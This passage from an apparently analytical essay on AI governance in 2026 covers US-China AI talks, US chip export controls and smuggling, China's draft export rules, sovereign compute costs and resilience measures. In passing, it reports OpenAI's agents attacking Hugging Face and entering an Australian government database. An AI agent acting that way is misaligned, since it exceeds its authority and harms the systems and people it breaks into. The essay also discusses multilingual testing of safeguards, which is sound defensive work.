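Bessent had larger hopes for the dialogue, and said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place or whether the channel is working yet. Two days before Trump and Xi met again, EconoTimes described the round as still due, and the Chinese account of their meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel.

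### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, lasted an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump then told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress the technology.

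A day later, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on the September summit, so readers can compare the two rounds.

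| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | "Super intelligence", which the White House said both sides had agreed to use | "AI" |
| Next dialogue (September) | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Safeguards (Shenzhen) | "Minimum guardrails", without a definition | More communication and coordination against security risks; no mention of guardrails |
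| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | A human must always take part | AI must always remain under human control; no mention of military decisions |

The September accounts match on all substantive points. The Shenzhen accounts overlap only on the general idea of human control, which Xi had already endorsed in Washington. China has not contradicted Bessent, and Xi's principle could include military decisions, but Bessent's interview is weak evidence of a Chinese commitment. When Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their official accounts.

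Bessent also described the military understanding in two ways, first as human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as human involvement in "major" actions and operations. If a general ordered an offensive and a drone picked its own targets during it, that would violate the first description but might satisfy the second. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

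The meeting also took place three days after the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could define "minimum".

### A short list of catastrophes

If the two powers want something more definite, they could limit themselves to dangers that neither wants. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed a compact of this kind in July 2026. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sets out the four risks:

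- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or on the command and control of nuclear weapons
- help for terrorists or other rogue actors in making biological or chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation on a very large scale
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control

Governments would apply extra scrutiny only to the most powerful models. The proposal identifies them partly by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A data centre with 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the lower figure in a little under five months. Computation is easier to measure than danger, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. But as methods improve, developers can get the same capability from less computation, so the proposal also considers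 what a model can do and would have governments review the threshold.

Developers would test such models for the four dangers before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours, roughly the deadline already in New York's RAISE Act. That may be too slow for a warning system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over five days in July, and a company that noticed such an attack at the start could wait three days before reporting it.

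The evidence for the compact is that governments are already adopting similar rules separately. South Korean law and a Chinese technical framework both use a reference point near 10²⁶ operations, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress has a comparable threshold. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, requires tests for extreme risks before release. These signs are encouraging, but the article overstates the convergence. It presents Trump's June executive order as a move towards testing before release, but Tanner and colleagues found that the order doesn't directly mention testing and that its only stated purpose for early access is to identify which models it covers.

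Two of the four risks would also be hard for the two governments to agree on. Both countries conduct cyber operations, and a promise to restrain AI in that field would require each to give up a weapon. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which attackers were already using, was for American labs to stay ahead. Manipulation is harder still, because Beijing and Washington would not agree on which political speech counts as manipulation. A list limited to biological terrorism and loss of control would be easier to defend, because neither government gains if a terrorist makes a pathogen or if an AI system stops obeying the company that built it.

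Chatham House doubts that even a modest agreement could be enforced at present. It argues that rivalry has stalled talks on global AI governance. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement, because it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to secret model weights and training processes. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis makes doing nothing clearly worse than cooperating.

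The argument about American incentives leaves out competition with China. Regulation at home does not slow Chinese developers, and American executives cite Chinese competition as a main reason to keep going. When Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). An agreement that restrained both sides would offer American companies a limit on their Chinese competitors, which domestic law cannot. But each side would have to trust that the other was complying, which brings back the problem of inspections. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI as a competitive asset makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

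The two presidents discussed AI repeatedly during the year and agreed to open a channel, so "standstill" is too strong a word. But Chatham House's view on enforceable limits fits the outcome of both summits. It may also be right about timing, since Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Even so, governments would be better placed to respond to an AI crisis if they had already agreed on test methods and knew whom to call.

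### Who gave them the right, and who has to comply?

The first objection to small agreements is that they lack legitimacy, which is also why countries such as Barbados want a universal forum. Sierra Leone's signature in Paris doesn't resolve this, because one low-income country cannot speak for the others.

The strength of the objection depends on what the group decides. If the United States and China promise not to let AI launch a major military operation, they restrict only themselves and make other countries safer, so they need nobody's permission. A protocol to keep advanced models away from "rogue actors" is different because someone has to decide who counts as rogue. After the June order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, European governments have reason to ask who would draw up the list. Outsiders should have a say in such decisions because they are directly affected.

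Small groups can also turn into rival blocs. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. By then, 24 parties had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chatham House sees Pax Silica as a shift from alliances based on shared values to alliances based on shared economic interest. A country that depends on both the United States and China may hesitate to join a group that appears to favor either one. The Paris group could attract such countries by offering them training, evaluation results and a role in writing the tests. The declaration currently offers outsiders a public repository, but not the money or privileged market access that drew latecomers into the Montreal Protocol.

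The second objection is that none of these texts is binding. That matters less for promises that governments benefit from keeping. A government that warns its rival about a runaway agent also protects itself, because the agent could attack the government's own networks next and the rival may be able to help stop it. Shared test methods save work for everyone who uses them. Such arrangements can last without penalties as long as participants find them useful.

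A promise to delay a powerful model is much harder to keep. The developer gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, and it will be tempted to break the promise if it suspects that a competitor has already broken theirs. The signatories would need some way to check on one another, because a declaration that doesn't provide one is unlikely to last when competition is close.

Voluntary promises can also become law. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish the kind of safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul a year earlier. The nine governments that signed in Paris could likewise require independent evaluation and incident reporting by law. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to comply to do business in Britain or Japan, even if the United States never signed.

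## The case for national control of chips and models

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department filed a rule limiting how much AI computing power Chinese companies can rent outside China. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US did not need China's consent, and the rule already applies even though affected companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. By contrast, the UN's Global Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027.

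This freedom to act alone is the main attraction of national control. The United States is home to most of the frontier developers and to Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, so it can restrict both without a rival's agreement. Supporters see no reason to give up a lead in exchange for promises nobody can check. John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on China, said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

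### Why American officials reject global governance

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he objects because he does not think AI can lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". Trump took a similar position at the UN General Assembly in September, promising not to "stifle growth" of AI, which he called bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He added that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely.

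In Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House is "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of ...", though it will discuss some security threats with allies. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes Helberg's alternative for other countries, "innovation sovereignty". They would contribute to new technology in partnership with other free-market economies and stop trying to build the whole supply chain at home.

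Some officials have doubted the danger itself. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" at a Security Council debate in 2025. That fits badly with the administration's own export controls. The November rule warns that advanced models could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction and coordinate cyber-espionage, so officials evidently think the models can be dangerous, at least in the wrong hands.

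The risk of cheating is a better argument for national control than objections to bureaucracy. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training models above a certain size. If an American company broke the agreement, a journalist or whistleblower would probably expose it. A Chinese laboratory might be able to continue in secret, and the United States would find out only when the new model appeared. Export controls require much less trust, because a laboratory that never receives the chips cannot train on them.

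A lead can also help with safety, because a developer that is a year ahead can spend three months on extra testing and still be ahead. But export controls do not require developers to use the time that way.

### Following a chip through the rules

Take a shipment of Nvidia H100s, a common AI processor, from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. The seller first works out whether the chip is powerful enough for the controls to apply. The Commerce Department's measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

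989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The department set its main threshold at 4,800 in 2023, and the H100's score is more than three times that. A second test, which compares performance with the chip's area, covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine.

American law applies to the shipment even though it never enters the United States. Under the "foreign direct product rule", Washington controls certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, or in factories that use American equipment, as TSMC's do. Another rule covers foreign products that contain American parts, such as a Taiwanese server with Nvidia chips. It normally exempts products with only a small share of American content. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule removes that exemption for chips going to a prohibited use.

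Sellers have needed a licence to sell to China since 2022, and since 19 November have needed one for Malaysia too, unless the buyer is an American-headquartered company. Officials can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions. They can also become stricter or more lenient without changing the threshold. In January 2026, for example, the department began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them.

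Finally, the seller has to find out who the customer is and who owns it. A data centre company registered in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A seller can't avoid the problem by not asking, because US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it.

### The rule of 19 November

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, narrows this gap by controlling the hardware. A company now needs a licence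 to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to firms headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 of them would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶-operation reference point. A Chinese bank can therefore rent enough chips for ordinary business, but a frontier developer can't rent enough to train a frontier model.

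Linked data centres count as one. A Chinese developer could presumably still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected centres. This would help little with training, which requires thousands of chips working together, but it might be enough to run many copies of a finished model.

Other parts of the rule deal with the routes that chips have taken to China:

- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because officials think buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on.
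- A data centre that already supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.
- Chip designers from restricted countries have fewer ways to get advanced chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's.
- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a worse status in the American licensing system.

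The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. This removes a control on the weights of some AI models, but the US government can still restrict models by direct order, as it did in June 2026 when it suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models.

The history of US chip controls weakens the claim that national control is fast. Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it took four more years to restrict rentals. A government acting alone doesn't need its rivals to agree, but its own industry, its allies and an upcoming election may still delay it for a long time.

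### China's version

China is also preparing to use export controls. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The additions include technology for models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters could apply to transfer restricted technology, but not prohibited technology. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited group would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical information infrastructure.

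AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A hospital in Kenya could use a restricted Chinese model on the developer's servers, but the developer would need permission to install it on the hospital's servers. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

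| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules control | Advanced chips and large-scale rental of them | 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents |
| Whom they target | Mainly Chinese-headquartered companies, with extra licences for five other countries | No particular country, according to the commerce ministry |
| Remote use | Needs a licence above 12 million TPP | Exempt |
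| Status in December 2026 | In force | Draft, with advance registration of some transfers since 16 October |

The ministry calls the revision routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), and has cited the risk of "misuse and abuse". The exemption for remote use makes sense on those grounds, since a developer can watch for abuse on its own servers. It also lets Chinese companies sell AI services abroad without revealing how those services work. Three weeks before the draft appeared, China's ambassador told the Security Council that AI was a shared asset for all humanity.

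### How many chips get through?

Export controls also pose a verification problem, because officials need to know where the chips ended up. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were reaching China this way.

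Huang didn't say how many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The lowest figure would half fill a 20,000-chip data centre, and the middle one would fill seven. The range is too wide to tell whether smuggling is a minor problem or a major source of supply.

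Prosecutions reveal only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of the think tank's middle estimate for one year.

Senators were most interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes how such a company could pass an end-user check. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore entity. Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed had no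 customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it soon had a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sellers needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang denies that he believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and described new Nvidia technology for detecting it. McGuire concludes that Washington took a risk by leaving so much enforcement to private companies. That seems right, since a chip seller has a reason not to examine an eager buyer too closely.

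The November licences would have required Megaspeed's suppliers to ask permission, but there are other ways round the controls. McGuire points out that American rules still let companies sell AI chips to Chinese firms in the United States. Congress may tighten the law before the end of the year. One bill would write the ban on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling China a whole class of advanced chipmaking machines.

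### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The evidence that export controls on chips affect Chinese AI developers is indirect, because nobody can observe what those developers would have built with unlimited chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. China's small share of the world's largest AI supercomputers also suggests the controls have an effect, though American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway.

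Critics of the export controls also often cite DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in late 2024 on only 2,048 Nvidia chips and matched the performance of far more expensive American models. They conclude that Chinese engineers learned to be efficient because chips were scarce. Supporters reply that the chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which the US government banned a year later. In their view, DeepSeek succeeded because the original threshold was badly set.

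Both readings can be true. A shortage of chips doesn't stop a good team from training one good model, but it limits how many experiments the team can run and how many customers it can serve. The controls are therefore more likely to reduce the scale of Chinese AI than to keep any particular capability out of China.

### Lost sales, substitutes and retaliation

Huang argues in his written statement that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will write their software for another company's, and Nvidia will lose both the sales and its hold on the market. Nvidia did lose money in 2025, when it took a $4.5 billion charge after Washington began to require licences for a chip the company had designed for China. But as long as Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it can sell to American buyers the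 chips it doesn't sell in China. Huang's argument will become stronger if supply catches up with demand.

The administration has never fully settled this argument. In 2025, Kratsios said that the "highest end of semiconductors" should fall under export controls but that the government still wanted the world to use American technology (Nextgov, *White House tech director breaks down plan to balance AI national security*). Which chips count as high-end has changed with the politics.

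A more lasting worry is substitution, because the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips they might otherwise have ignored. Supporters answer that Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years before 2022 and would have subsidised Huawei regardless. They add that Huawei can't make enough chips. The official in charge of US export controls told Congress in June 2025 that it could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That figure is now old. It also depended on controls on chipmaking machines, for which Washington needs the help of the Netherlands and Japan, so even a policy that doesn't require a rival's consent requires some cooperation from allies.

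China can also retaliate. In December 2024, it banned exports of several minerals used in chipmaking to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new American curbs could test the détente between the two countries. The détente has held so far, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead. The controls may do more damage later, if Washington wants Beijing to answer an urgent message about a runaway AI agent.

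### What other countries get out of it

Chip controls have fairly clear benefits for the United States, even though some chips get past them. They make large-scale AI slower and more expensive for its main rival, and American officials learn from licence applications who is buying what. Washington can also loosen the controls in return for something it wants.

Other countries share only some of this benefit. If fewer developers can train a dangerous model, a hospital in Portugal is a little safer, at no expense to Portugal. But chip controls restrain only foreign developers. They did nothing to prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026 or getting into an Australian government database. A country worried about accidents at American laboratories needs Washington to regulate those laboratories, and officials such as Kratsios don't want an international body to demand that.

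National controls leave some countries worse off. A Malaysian company that wants to build a large data centre in Johor must now apply to Washington for the chips, while an American company building there needs only to report what it ships. Whatever its purpose, this exemption favours American ownership of computing power in Malaysia, which adds to the concentration that worries the UN's scientific panel. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) promises allies "real AI sovereignty", but a Malaysian government that runs its services on these chips would need American licences to replace them.

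Chinese technology only partly solves the problem. A country can keep any Chinese model it has already downloaded, but under the October draft, Beijing could refuse to let that country run a restricted model on its own servers.

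## The case for self-reliance and resilience

Countries that buy their AI from abroad can't change American or Chinese export rules, but self-reliance and resilience can limit the damage if a supplier cuts them off or an attacker gets in. Self-reliance means owning or sharing enough compute, skilled staff and testing capacity to keep essential AI services running without a foreign supplier's permission. Resilience means preparing hospitals, banks and other institutions to withstand attacks and failures and to recover quickly. Neither is enough on its own, because a national AI model won't stop criminals from hacking a hospital, and a hospital with excellent security still loses its diagnostic software if the developer withdraws it.

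### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Politicians use "sovereign AI" for at least four arrangements, and each protects against something different.

| Arrangement | What the country gains | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company's data centre on national soil | Its courts can reach the machines, and data can stay in the country | The owner, the owner's home government, and foreign suppliers of models and chips |
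| A data centre with a domestic owner | No foreign operator can switch off the machines or put other customers first | Foreign models and replacement chips |
| A model from a domestic developer | No foreign developer can withdraw it, and the country can influence its training | Foreign chips, and a foreign operator if the model runs on that operator's cloud |
| An open-weight model on local servers | Nobody can withdraw the copy, and users' data stays in the country | Foreign chips, and usually a foreign developer for the next version |

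The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows why the differences matter. If a European agency had been using Mythos through an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt, it would have lost the model the same day. European ownership of the data centre would not have helped, because Anthropic had to withdraw the model itself. The agency would have needed a model that nobody in Washington could withdraw, either one from a European developer or one it had already downloaded.

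Downloading an AI model costs much less than training one, a point the UN's scientific panel made in a brief on 22 November. The brief found that countries can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel thinks a country can adapt a language model at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. For example, a health ministry in Senegal could rent chips for a few weeks to train an open-weight model further on clinic notes in Wolof, then run it on its own servers. It would depend on the cloud company only for those weeks.

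The developer couldn't withdraw the ministry's copy, but it would become outdated, and the developer might not publish the next version. The ministry would also have to do its own safety work. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. A Chinese model on an isolated server can't send patients' data to Beijing, but it still reflects its developer's decisions about what to teach it and which subjects it should avoid.

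Critics object that developers cannot enforce their controls on misuse once a model's weights are public. This is a weak argument against downloading a model that is already public, since attackers can download it too. The objection applies much more strongly to funding a more powerful model and publishing its weights. A government that needs such a model could keep the weights on its own servers, as closed developers do.

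Many public services don't need a powerful general model. The panel also recommends narrower systems for specific tasks, which let countries avoid many of the risks. For example, software that reads chest X-rays can't help someone break into a power grid.

### What 10,000 chips would buy

Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives no size or price for these pools, but a rough estimate is possible.

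Suppose the 15 full members of the Caribbean Community bought 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that each would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. At the midpoint:

10,000 × $35,000 = $350 million

Chips typically make up a little over half the cost of an AI data centre, so the whole project might cost about $600 million. It would need about 20 megawatts of electricity, more than a tenth of Barbados's peak demand.

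OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that the company would have well over a million GPUs running by the end of the year. The Caribbean pool would be less than 1 per cent of that fleet. It would have to run without interruption for a little over four months to reach the 10²⁶-operation reference point, and nobody could use it for anything else during that time. A million similar chips could do the same work in less than a day and a half, if the developer could use all of them at once.

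The pool looks much better for running models. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, so eight Blackwells, with about 1.5 terabytes in total, can hold one copy. An equal share of the pool would give each country about 667 chips, enough for 83 copies, and each copy can answer many people at once. That should be plenty for the ministries and hospitals of a small island state.

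A rich bloc can afford more, but its plans are still smaller than those of the largest developers. In early 2025, the European Union launched a 200 billion euro AI investment programme, including 20 billion euros for four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them would together have about half as many chips as Altman expected OpenAI to have by the end of 2025. At Huang's prices, the chips for one gigafactory would cost about $3.5 billion, excluding the building, so the plan also relies on private investors.

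The most common objection to sovereign compute is that the chips would all come from the same few foreign suppliers. Owning the chips doesn't remove this dependence, but it delays the effects of a cut-off. A customer who rents computing power can lose it overnight, while a government that owns its chips can keep using them for perhaps five years. In that time it could negotiate, find another supplier or wait for a new government in Washington.

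Sharing a pool also creates a new dependence on neighbours. If the machines were in Barbados, a Jamaican hospital would rely on Barbadian courts and the Barbadian electricity grid, and a hurricane there could cut off its access. Someone would have to decide whether weather forecasters or hospitals had priority during a storm. McNeil calls questions about how states should build computing capacity "fundamentally political", and this would be one of them. The members could agree in advance on a minimum share for each country and put some of the machines on a second island.

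Regional projects can also help protect users from currency swings. Chatham House mentions an African "AI factory" initiative that prices its services in local currencies. If a country's currency loses a third of its value against the dollar, a university's American cloud bill rises by half in local currency. Local pricing protects the university from that increase, though the initiative still has to pay for imported chips.

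### The proposed Global Fund on AI

The poorest countries can't easily borrow for any of this. Guterres's report to the United Nations General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet, few experts and little usable data, and private investors expect too low a return to lend to them. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

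Guterres proposes a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, to help these countries reach tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country has some computing power in its universities or government institutions and is trying out AI in fields such as health and farming. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipient countries would steer the fund, and independent technical panels would assess its investments. The fund could release money as countries meet agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does.

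The United Nations counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small islands. If $3 billion were split evenly among them, each would get about $33 million. That would buy roughly 540 chips at the Caribbean pool's cost of about $60,000 per installed chip, with nothing left for staff or electricity. The report sensibly suggests that the poorest countries start with a small amount of local computing power and rent the rest.

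Renting again raises McNeil's worry about dependence, and *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco and Adan, 2026) warns of a similar lock-in for low- and lower-middle-income countries. Besides training people, the fund could pay for data, which a country also keeps when it changes supplier. A good collection of Wolof medical records will work with the next model as well as the current one, whereas a chip is obsolete within a few years. The UN panel found that data and its management have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment.

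Raising the money may be the hardest part. In February 2026 Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in July he promised to present recommendations soon, and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training and exchange network. The fund was still a proposal in November.

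One idea in the 2025 report is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion in transactions. The report's model for this is an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or only about $130 million a year. Technology companies could decline to donate, but airlines had to collect the charge because governments such as France's made it compulsory.

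### Testing at home

A small state can afford to test models much sooner than it can afford to build them. In November, the panel recommended local-language tests. One reason to run them is that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Native speakers can help build the tests.

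For example, a team in Dakar could write 500 harmful requests in French, translate them into Wolof, and compare how often a model refuses them in each language. If the model refused 480 of the French requests and only 350 of the Wolof ones, the health ministry would have good reason not to use it with Wolof speakers until the developer fixed the problem. A few linguists and engineers could run this test without owning a data centre, provided they had access to the model.

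Testing helps a country choose a supplier, but it doesn't stop the supplier from leaving. It also doesn't protect the country from models that others use against it.

### Why some researchers put resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. AI might speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years.

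In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to easily overcome such obstacles and with people who want to preserve existing institutions as they are. In medicine, they ask how to speed up drug testing. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on making models behave well or keeping them from people who would misuse them. If attackers will have good tools anyway, their targets need to be harder to damage.

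The weakness in this argument is that attackers may face fewer obstacles than defenders. A hospital needs a budget, a supplier and perhaps a regulator's approval to replace an old server, while a criminal gang can start using a new model without any of these. Slow organisational change gives society time to adapt to AI in offices and schools, but it can leave a hospital more exposed to attack. That strengthens the case for working on resilience now, though the same obstacles will make the work slow.

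### Patches, hospitals, banks and DNA orders

The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which didn't involve AI, shows how much an organisation can lose by being slow to install security fixes. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Two months earlier, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw the attack used, but many computers still didn't have it.

Once a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and AI could help them build an attack sooner. If they need 30 days to build one and a hospital takes 60 days to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 59 days. The hospital can reduce that to six days by installing fixes within a week.

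To move that fast, it needs an accurate list of its software, automatic updates where they are safe, and money to replace machines that no longer get fixes. Regulators may also have to approve changes to medical devices more quickly, the kind of institutional reform Kapoor and colleagues want. None of this helps against a flaw that attackers find before the software company does.

Hospitals need to prepare for attacks that succeed. Criminals locked the Irish health service's computers in May 2021 and handed over the decryption key within a week, but staff still needed about four months to recover all the servers. Backups are much more useful if staff have practised restoring them. Hospitals can also keep paper procedures ready and divide their networks so that an infected computer at reception can't reach the scanners.

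A convincing voice or face is no longer good evidence of identity for banks and their customers. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. Calling a colleague back on a known number might have stopped the transfers. A bank can also delay large payments to new recipients and limit how much an AI agent can move in an hour. These measures work against any fraudster, whichever model they use, but they slow legitimate payments.

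Biosecurity depends partly on the companies that make DNA to order. They can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Resilience depends on this process of attack and repair, but the 3 per cent still missed is worrying. Screening also can't be entirely national, since a customer may be able to order from a company abroad that doesn't check.

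Most of these measures cost far less than a national data centre, but the countries that most need them often lack the people to carry them out. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the Bridgetown summit that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) attributes the figures to the World Bank. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them probably have no team. Training a few dozen people in each of these countries would be a good use of the proposed fund.

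### When the harm is faster than the defence

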